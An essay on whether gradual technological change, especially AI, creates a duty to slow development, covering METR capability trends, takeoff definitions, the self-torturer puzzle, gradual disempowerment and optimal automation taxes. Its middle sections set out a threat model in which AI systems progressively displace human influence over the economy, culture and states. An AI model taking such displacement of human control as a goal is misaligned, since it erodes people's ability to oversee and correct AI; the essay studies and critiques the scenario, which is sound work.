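# Gradual change and the duty to slow technological development

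## Gradual change, speed and duties about pace

The ethics of technological pace concerns how fast new technologies should develop and spread, and who, if anyone, should slow them. People have argued about this at least since English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and today the debate is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Many technologies have transformed whole societies without anyone choosing the result at any one moment. Electric power, for example, took decades to spread from the first generating stations to factories and homes, one connection at a time. If AI transforms society in the same gradual way, does anyone have a duty to slow it?

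Small steps seem reassuring because people can spot and correct a mistake before taking the next step, but they also seem dangerous because no single step looks important enough to stop. Both judgments depend on what "gradual" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### Four senses of "gradual"

A "gradual" change can mean one that comes in small steps, each minor compared with what existed before, or one without a discontinuity, meaning a jump that breaks with the earlier trend. A change that is gradual in one sense is usually gradual in the other, but not always. A company that releases one much stronger model every two years takes large steps, but each may still fall on the previous trend. A growth rate can also triple overnight, which breaks the trend, while each day's increment stays tiny.

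People also call a change gradual when it is slow relative to their ability to adapt. A rate of change that a software firm absorbs easily may overwhelm a legislature that meets for a few months a year, so the same development can be gradual for the firm and not for the legislature. Sometimes "gradual" means hard to notice. Part of the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI systems bit by bit, is that the loss would be hard to notice. Whether people notice a change depends on who is watching and with what instruments. Tide gauges and satellites detect a rise in sea level of a few millimetres a year that no bather would see, while the public can completely miss a rapid advance inside a closed laboratory.

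In the strict sense, a change is gradual if it proceeds by small steps without a sudden jump, whatever its speed. This definition concerns only the change itself. Whether the people who live through it can keep up, or see it happening, is a separate question.

### Gradual is not slow

A quantity that doubles every four months grows by about 19 percent each month and a little under 0.6 percent each day. Anyone comparing two neighbouring days would see little change. After one year the quantity is eight times its starting value, and after ten years, or thirty doublings, it is roughly a billion times its starting value.

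A quantity that stays flat for ten years and then doubles overnight grows by an average factor of 2^(1/10) a year over the decade, which is about 1.07, or 7 percent growth. That average rate is slow, even though the whole change happens in one night.

Speed and shape therefore vary independently, so a forecaster who says only that AI will develop gradually has not said how long people will have to react to it.

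### What the measurements of AI show

Current measurements of AI look much more like the quantity that doubles every four months. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives a model over a hundred software tasks, works out how long each would take a human expert (mostly by paying skilled people to do it), and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity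 at a finite date.

METR published the newest reading, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing figures from the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about 21 percent a month and tenfold a year.

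METR's estimate of the doubling time looks more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. Its method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have few successful human attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the figure for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed.

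An index can also rise smoothly while performance on individual tasks jumps. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. An employer who cares about one task may therefore see models go from useless to dependable between two releases, while the average over all tasks rises gradually.

The larger limit is that these tasks have answers a computer can check. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and the models did badly on them. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

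Data from inside the companies also show no sign of a jump. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models can do real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with an 80 percent success rate, and that the lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are therefore 33 and 41 times too long. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply. This seriously challenges the 3.6-month figure as a measure of real research, although a few months of data from one company, partly adjusted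 by Naam himself, are not enough to establish a better one.

The pace can itself change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, trace much of the speed-up to rising spending and other inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can hardly settle the matter. If the estimate is right, development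 that was already fast became about twice as fast in a year, while still advancing by small steps.

### "Slow" takeoff

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for the passage of AI from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The research project AI Impacts compares two ways of classifying takeoffs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, classified them by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

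Christiano's "slow" is very quick by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, while one growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. If the world moved from four-year doublings to one-year doublings within a few years, the transition would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano's test requires growth to pass through "very high" on its way to "extreme", so a world that went straight from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling would fail it.

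He also expected a slow takeoff to bring large effects sooner, relative to the arrival of the strongest systems. He reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful. That AI would not double world output in a year, but it might raise growth to something like 50 percent. The gap between the two is probably a matter of years, so by the time the strongest systems arrive, weaker ones would already have upended the economy and perhaps the military balance. People who expect a fast takeoff think that weaker systems lack something essential and will matter little until late, so the world will look fairly familiar right up to the takeoff.

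World output is an imperfect measure of the pace of change. A new technology can lower measured output at first, while firms spend on reorganising, and people could lose control over events before economic growth changes at all. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano thought gradual change more likely but put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

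Christiano's more recent remarks show that a belief in gradual change need not be reassuring. In November 2026, Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, adds that such an early date is an outlier even among people who fear these outcomes.

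### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a much calmer account in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Its descriptive part separates the stages a technology passes through, and Narayanan's slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. Invention produces methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins with early adopters, such as people who use AI to make simple apps, and ends with adaptation, when people and institutions reorganise around what the technology allows. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects to take decades.

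All of this is consistent with METR's curve, which measures capabilities. Capabilities are part of invention, and diffusion accounts for most of the decades. Capabilities could grow tenfold a year while their effects on hospitals, courts and factories arrive only as fast as those institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano mainly about the delay between capability and use. He expects very powerful AI to show up in world output within years, which requires short delays, while they expect long ones.

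According to a critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and to rely on resilience. They also warn that drastic interventions premised on uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience means being able to react quickly to unforeseen effects, rather than trying to predict or prevent every harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends resilience from catastrophic risks to more diffuse ones. It also says that "normal" does not trivialise the work of adapting, and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology".

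Christiano's definition, by contrast, classifies possible futures and includes no recommendation. A person could fully accept it and favour a moratorium, a subsidy or no intervention.

### From description to prescription

A description of a change does not by itself imply how fast the change ought to proceed. David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he complained of writers who move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how.

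The argument "AI will change society gradually, so nobody needs to slow it" is invalid as it stands. It would be valid with a moral premise, such as "nobody has a duty to slow a change that leaves people time to adapt", and the factual claim that this gradual change does leave them time. Someone else could accept the same forecast but add the premise "people ought to slow any change that they cannot reverse and did not choose". If AI is such a change, the opposite conclusion follows. The forecast supports neither conclusion without a moral premise, which is usually the contested part of the argument.

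Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic interventions also depends on an unstated premise, that governments ought to avoid policies that make things worse. Nobody will deny this, but applying it requires deciding what counts as worse, for whom and over what period, and how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the certain loss of some benefits. A reader who gives catastrophe enormous weight could think their forecast is the most likely one and still want to slow AI in case it is wrong.

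People who describe AI in opposite ways can also agree on policy. In *ai is not normal technology*, the same critic grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is a normal technology. Yet the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reasons. Because AI is not normal, the critic argues, Western countries must not slow their defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones. That argument also has a moral premise about whose control over the technology is worth protecting.

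Descriptions of the pace of change still matter because they establish what is at stake and which duties anyone could carry out, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A duty to slow diffusion may require little beyond what already happens if diffusion takes decades, but a duty to wait for the evidence before each new step requires a great deal if capabilities grow tenfold a year.

### Slowing invention, slowing adoption, pausing and pacing

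Any measure that makes a development arrive later than it otherwise would counts as slowing it. A technology can therefore be slowed and still grow very fast by the standards of most industries. A safety test that adds a month to every release slows development, even if nobody designed it to.

A cap on the computing power used to train new models slows invention, while a rule that hospitals may not use a diagnostic system before a clinical trial slows only adoption. Much ordinary law regulates adoption or particular uses. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work they admire, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against existing harms, such as deepfakes and worker displacement. So someone can oppose every limit on invention and still support strict limits on use.

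Slowing adoption delays a technology's benefits and harms to the public but does little about what developers do with their own systems. If METR is right that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its own research, rules about selling to hospitals would not have affected it. Slowing invention takes effect at an earlier stage and delays good applications along with bad ones.

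Measures also differ in form. A pause halts a specified activity for a limited time, while pacing holds development to a chosen rate or ties the rate to evidence of safety. The capability in the earlier example, which would double every four months, could be slowed by a six-month pause at the start, followed by a return to the old rate, or by pacing that allows a doubling only every eight months.

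| | Level after one year | Level after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing | 8 times the start | 64 times |
| Six-month pause, then the old rate | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Pacing at one doubling every eight months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

After a year, the pause and pacing have caused the same delay. From then on, the delay from the pause stays at six months, while the delay from pacing keeps growing. The pause may achieve even less than the table suggests, because researchers go on having ideas and companies go on buying chips while it lasts, and progress could run faster than before once it ends. Pacing has a practical difficulty too, since whoever enforces it needs an agreed measure of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has offered one for "future pacing efforts", based on how well a model predicts text.

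The claim that AI ought to slow down is vague because it could refer to several different duties, such as pausing training for six months, holding down the yearly rate of progress indefinitely, or keeping an untested system out of a hospital.

### Duties that can be outweighed, and people who may never exist

In philosophy, a pro tanto duty is one that has real weight but that other duties can outweigh. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and comes upon a road accident on the way ought to stop and help, but the promise still counts, so they owe the friend an explanation. The question of whether gradual change creates a duty to slow AI makes most sense in these terms. Gradual change creates a pro tanto duty only if its gradualness is itself a reason to slow down. To show that a company or a government ought, all things considered, to slow AI, one would also have to weigh that reason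 against the reasons for speed, such as cures that a slowdown would delay.

Much of that weighing depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, we should judge an act by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The loss to a patient who dies because a treatment came a year late therefore counts, but never coming into existence is not a loss, because there is no one to suffer it.

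On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count when comparing outcomes. Human extinction would then be terrible not only because everyone alive would die, but also because it would prevent all the lives that might have followed. Someone who holds the person-affecting view and expects AI to save many lives in a year may see a year's delay as a great loss, while someone who holds the impersonal view may see it as a small one if they think it makes a long future even slightly more likely. The pace of technology also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people will exist depending on the pace chosen. On a strict person-affecting view, those people are left out of the comparison, and nearly all that matters is how the choice affects people alive now.

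## Whether small steps create a duty of their own

Anyone who thinks that gradualness is itself a reason to slow AI needs an argument that starts from the small steps and not from some particular harm that AI might do. It could run like this:

1. Each step in the series is acceptable compared with the situation just before it.
2. The series as a whole leads somewhere unacceptable.
3. Nobody judges the series as a whole, because people only ever decide on the next step.
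4. So someone ought to judge the whole series and constrain it.

The conclusion also needs a moral premise, that people ought to prevent an unacceptable outcome when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, but few would reject that. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Reading spread through Europe over centuries of small steps that nobody judged as a whole, and hardly anyone thinks that someone ought to have stopped it. The fact that a change is gradual does not show that its outcome is bad. At most, it explains why people end up with an outcome they would refuse if offered it outright.

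### One person and a dial

The simplest test case involves only one person. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes, and then the dial returns to its previous setting. He then either stays at that setting or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He can never move down.

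A man is offered $10,000 every week to accept an increase in pain too small to notice. Each offer looks like a good bargain. If he accepts every time, after about 19 years he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would gladly give back all the money to be free of the pain.

Perhaps he has simply miscalculated. If avoiding the pain at the top is worth more than $10 million to him, then the average harm from each of the thousand steps outweighs the $10,000 he gets for it, so at least some steps were not worth taking, even though he could not feel the difference. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest he could find out by trying each setting many times and recording how often he calls it "moderately painful", which might be 3.7 percent of the time at one setting and 4 percent at the next. On this view, the first premise of the argument is false, and small steps create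 no special duty, only a need to count small harms properly.

In 2012 Tenenbaum and Raffman rejected that answer in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They argue that the man may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe a setting on other occasions. They also think the puzzle remains even when the odds are fully known. If each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of starting a cancer, every decision to smoke one more is identical to the last, so there is no particular cigarette at which the risk starts to outweigh the benefit.

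In their own solution, Tenenbaum and Raffman treat a life fairly free of pain as a "vague project", meaning one that no single moment completes or ruins. Writing a book is another example, since no particular hour of work is necessary, but someone who never works on the book will not write it. Rationality requires only that the choices together produce an acceptable result, and at any given moment the person may work on the project but does not have to. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is. They think that if the same man received the offer only once, he ought to take the money.

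If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, people can go wrong over a series of steps without going wrong at any one of them, and a regulator who approves each step on its merits could make that mistake. This is the best support for the argument from small steps. The two solutions also lead to different advice. Quinn thought the man should choose an acceptable stopping point beforehand and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he only has to stop somewhere acceptable. Suppose he plans to stop at 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there, with more money and no more pain than he can accept. In their view, he has done nothing irrational.

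Their leniency suits the self-torturer, who controls the dial, knows what every setting feels like and bears all the pain himself. When a company takes the next step in building or adopting AI, it gets the payment while other people may suffer the harm. Its rivals can take further steps too, and nobody can try a much later stage of AI development and then return. A plan made in advance is therefore worth more in these conditions than in his.

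### Many people and one result

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which many people each take one small step. A thousand torturers each press a button once, and each press turns up the current on a thousand victims by too little for any victim to feel. The victims end up in severe pain, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act on its own harms no one.

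Under Parfit's principle, a company can't excuse automating one more department, or releasing a model slightly better than its rival's, by pointing out that the step changes very little by itself. But the principle applies only if the acts together do harm, which someone has to establish separately. It also doesn't depend on how quickly the acts follow one another. If the thousand torturers spread their button presses over ten years, the victims would still reach the same level of pain.

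In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) described a milder case, in which nobody does anything wrong. Travellers to Ithaca, New York, drove or flew in good weather and relied on the train in bad weather. Their fares did not cover the cost of running it all year, so the railway withdrew its passenger service. By Kahn's test, the market failed if residents would have pledged more each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep a train available than they spent on fares. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he argued that a hundred consumers can each choose an option and together bring about a result that they might have voted down if anyone had asked them about it.

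The remedy is to let people decide on the whole outcome at once. Living Economics, an educational site, points out that only a government can offer voters such a decision, and that governments often fail to because of lobbying or lack of foresight. So if there is a duty here, it falls mainly on governments and other bodies that can offer that decision, and only secondarily on the people who make the small choices.

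### Forgetting where the series began

People can't judge a whole series of small steps without knowing where it started, and they tend to lose track of that. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there, so as stocks shrink, each new generation accepts a smaller stock as normal. His evidence was anecdotal. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, complained that bluefin tuna were getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the waters between Denmark and Sweden, where tuna later became rare.

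Frances Moore and colleagues tested a similar idea with far more data in 2019. Using more than two billion tweets posted in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016, they measured how much people in each county wrote about the weather each week. Unusual temperatures drew more comment, but the effect faded if the county had seen similar temperatures in recent years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. But their tweets did not become any more cheerful. Extreme temperatures still bothered people who had stopped remarking on them, which suggests that they had got used to the weather without adapting to it. When Moore and colleagues measured projected temperatures against this moving baseline, warming over the rest of the century was barely distinguishable from zero.

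People tweet about what they find worth mentioning, and someone can stop mentioning the heat while still knowing that the climate is warming. They know this from weather station records, which began long before 2014. The study is therefore good evidence that people's impressions are a poor way to track slow change, but it gives no reason to think that measuring against a fixed starting point would fail.

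### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in the most detail. They assume no sudden jump in capabilities and no AI system that plots to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, these systems will no longer need people, and deliberate steering will weaken as well.

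In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and pay for labour about 60 percent. Firms pay people to work and earn money by making what people want. A firm that lets AI systems decide quickly and cheaply can undercut one that insists on human oversight, so competition pushes firms to hand over more decisions. As workers lose their wages, households buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and firms produce more for other buyers. People and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement. Wages may be a poor guide to what comes later, since in a simplified model inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

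Culture changes differently. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others. AI systems that write, select and spread cultural material could sustain such an ideology without healthy human followers. They could also try out new variants faster than societies learn to resist them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls the point about losing this check on harmful ideologies a great one.

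States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies, and its security from AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, needs much less from its citizens and could stop a protest before it started. The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the units of text AI models process, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Those two countries are better evidence for what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, than for absolute disempowerment,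 in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Norway complicates the comparison because it has plenty of oil and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters a great deal.

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state could make one another worse as easily as they could correct one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempted repairs can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. David Duvenaud, one of those colleagues, predicted in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that many people living on such an income would feel forced to become full-time activists, because campaigning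 for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. Kulveit writes in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that experts on one system tend to rely on another to fix the problem. Each suggestion is reasonable, but AI reduces the need for people in all the systems at once.

The authors propose four kinds of remedy:

- measuring human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely consumed content people still create;
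- limiting AI influence, through compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue;
- strengthening human influence, with faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that represent people's interests;
- research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems working for people, which they call "ecosystem alignment".

The paper does not include a general slowdown of AI research in its list. It predicts that the limits would serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

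### Would people really let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and he criticises the scenario for assuming that every feedback loop makes matters worse. He points to the history of weapons, where people chose whether to use an invention as well as whether to make it. As AI spreads, he expects movements and counter-movements, different paths in different countries, and possibly violent breaks triggered by people's expectations of powerful AI before it arrives. If he is right, the third premise of the argument from small steps is false, because a great many people would be judging the series of steps and fighting over it.

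Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that people and institutions who resist the pressure to replace humans will lose out to those who give in. This is plausible for a firm in a competitive market, but less so for an electorate, which can change the rules for every firm in the country. Jedlička argues convincingly that the scenario is one path among several and should not be treated as a forecast. But his alternative is hardly comforting, and he does not show that opposition would come in time or aim at the right things.

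Another objection is that people could keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is much stronger evidence that people would lose relative influence than that they would become destitute. Some readers expect the same pressures to concentrate power in the few people who control the AI systems rather than take it from everyone. That would be terrible, but people already have ordinary political reasons to oppose it, however gradually it happens.

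The premise that institutions serve people fairly well today is open to doubt. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If ordinary people's influence was already that weak, anyone who measures its decline from 2025 would repeat the mistake Pauly saw among fisheries scientists.

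Work from 2026 has mostly tried to identify where the process would begin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the teams' work reflects human values less well than unaided work does, but wins because it is faster or cheaper, the drift can start while a person is still nominally in charge. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how much the algorithms contributed, so this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

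### A duty to watch the series and fix where it stops

If the argument survives these objections, it supports a duty to monitor the whole series by comparing the present with a fixed starting point, not just with last year. Governments are the obvious bodies to do this, since they can compel companies to report and can put the large question to voters.

It also supports a duty to fix a stopping point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI need not lead to that, so a sensible stopping point would allow some reliance on AI but protect the ability to take a function back. For example, a country might let AI systems draft court judgments, but only while it keeps enough trained judges to do the work without them. *Position* argues that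 governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, and the same goes for any rule that only a government answerable to its citizens would adopt.

Any exact line will be somewhat arbitrary. If 500 trained judges are enough, 499 probably are too. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say that slightly overshooting such a line isn't irrational, which seems right for a single person. But drivers need a single speed limit that everybody can see and the police can enforce, even though the exact number is arbitrary too. Without an agreed line, each company can always say that the next step is as harmless as the last.

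None of this amounts to a duty to slow AI. If Quinn's self-torturer moved up one setting a month, he would need 83 years to reach the top, so slowing would help him only because he would probably die first. A society that lasts for many generations would still reach the same setting, but later.

Going slowly can even make the end result harder to avoid. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make falls steadily from 100 percent to zero, and that people compare their situation with five years earlier, as the tweets suggest. If the whole fall takes ten years, they see a loss of 50 percentage points. If it takes a century, they see a loss of only five, which they could easily miss or blame on something else.

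Slowing development does help someone who is already monitoring the series of steps. A capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold between yearly checks, so a regulator could find that the capability had passed the stopping point long before the latest check. If it doubled every two years, it would grow by only about 40 percent between checks. But the regulator could instead check every month. Where that is impractical, the limited speed at which regulators can work is a reason to slow down, rather than the small size of the steps.

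### Values have always changed

The economist Robin Hanson raises a deeper objection, questioning whether the end result of gradual change would be unacceptable. Later generations have always ended up with values that their ancestors would have disliked and had no vote on, so he asks why a similar change involving AI should be a catastrophe. In an exchange that Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson says that farming pushed people towards values such as obedience and hierarchy, and that growing wealth has since let them drift part of the way back to the values of foragers. His most confident prediction is that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances". Katja, arguing with him, says she would not mind coming to enjoy different foods but would mind losing the underlying value of enjoying her food. When she gives the example of AI systems that only want to make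 profit, Hanson answers that people already want profit.

Hanson has warned that cultural drift could do catastrophic harm because the pressures that used to weed out damaging norms have weakened, and Kulveit and colleagues cite these warnings. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* presents his view that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that made civilisations robust. He objects specifically to treating change through AI as uniquely alarming when human culture drifts too.

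The usual reply is that a change people endorse differs from one that merely happens to them. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* makes this point, and agrees with Hanson that it applies to human drift as much as to AI, which mainly adds urgency by speeding everything up. The distinction is real. Someone who turned against slavery after hearing former slaves describe it could explain the change and stand by it, while someone whose politics shifted because software kept showing him whatever held his attention might want his old opinions back once he found out.

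It is much harder to say whose endorsement counts. Many slaveholders would have rejected their descendants' views, but the descendants were right. Children generally endorse the values they grow up with, whatever produced them, so their approval proves little. A better test is whether people who understood how their values had changed would accept the process, and whether they could change course if they did not. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario fails that test if manipulation or competition drives the change and nobody can reverse it, whether the change takes ten years or three hundred.

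## Change that outruns the ability to adapt

The same change can do much more harm if it happens faster. The economic historian Karl Polanyi made this argument in *The Great Transformation* (1944), using the English enclosures as his example. Under the Tudors, landlords fenced off land and turned ploughed fields into pasture because wool paid better than grain, and many villagers lost their homes and work. Polanyi accepted that this was economic progress. The Tudor and early Stuart monarchs repeatedly passed laws against enclosure but never stopped it, and nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws were useless. Polanyi answered that laws that fail to stop a change may still slow it, and that the rate of a change often matters as much as its direction. If evicted villagers could find other work before poverty ruined them, the country could survive the change.

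His historical evidence is fairly weak. He himself says that landlords could sometimes escape the penalty by ploughing a single furrow across their pasture, and that they got their own servants onto the juries. His main reason for thinking the laws worked is that England came through without grave damage, but that could have had other causes.

The general argument doesn't depend on the Tudor example. People and institutions can adjust only so fast, and when a change outpaces them, some people suffer losses they would have avoided if the same change had come more slowly. If others could prevent those losses without giving up much, they have a pro tanto duty to do so. Unlike the argument from small steps, which requires a bad outcome, this one applies even to a change that everybody will eventually be glad of. It requires estimates of how fast people can adjust and how much would be lost by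 slowing the change, and economists have tried to calculate both.

### Workers who cannot leave in time

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) imagine workers with the same skills and pay, spread over many kinds of job. A new technology arrives that can do some of those jobs, and its cost falls year by year. Pay in the disrupted jobs falls with it, since no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, while pay in all the other jobs rises. Workers in the disrupted jobs want to move, but finding another job or learning new skills takes time, so only a small fraction do so each year. In the long run everyone has moved and earns more than before, but until then those still in the disrupted jobs get poorer.

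Lehr and Restrepo inferred the exit rate from wage data that the economist Guido Matias Cortes had analysed, without counting how many people left. Between 1985 and 2007, pay grew 16 percent less for Americans who had started in routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, than for similar people who had started in other jobs. That gap was about 70 percent as large as the fall in relative pay in the routine jobs themselves, so most of these workers can't have escaped the fall. The data fit an exit rate of 2.7 percent a year. At that rate, leaving retirement aside, about three quarters of the original workers are still in the same jobs after ten years.

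A tax on the technology makes it dearer for employers and so props up pay in the disrupted jobs. If the exit rate is fixed, the best tax in any year is

τ = Σ (ℓw / m) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w / ∂ln k)

The sum covers all kinds of job. In each, ℓ is the number of workers, w is their pay, and m is total spending on the technology. The ratio χ/χ̄ is the social value of one more dollar for those workers divided by its value for the average worker. The last term is the percentage by which their pay falls when employers use 1 percent more of the technology, k.

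Suppose the stuck workers' total pay is twice the spending on the technology, a dollar is worth 20 percent more to them than to the average worker, and 1 percent more technology lowers their pay by 0.2 percent. Their part of the sum is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or a tax of 8 percent. As they leave, ℓ shrinks and the tax falls towards zero.

For routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo put the best tax at 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995. It then fades, reaching 1 percent by 2020 in the version that ends soonest. They made the same calculation for Chinese imports into the United States and for Colombia's decision to open its markets in 1990.

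| | Automation of routine jobs, US | Chinese imports, US | Tariff cuts, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers leaving disrupted jobs each year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Disrupted workers as a share of the workforce | about 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Their loss without a gradual policy | 1–3% | 9.5–12% | 10–12% |
| Other workers' gain without a gradual policy | 8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Best policy | tax of 7.5–10% in 1985–95, then phased out | tax of 5–10% in 1991–2000, then phased out | extra tariff of 6–14% after a first cut, falling to 1–5% by 2020 |

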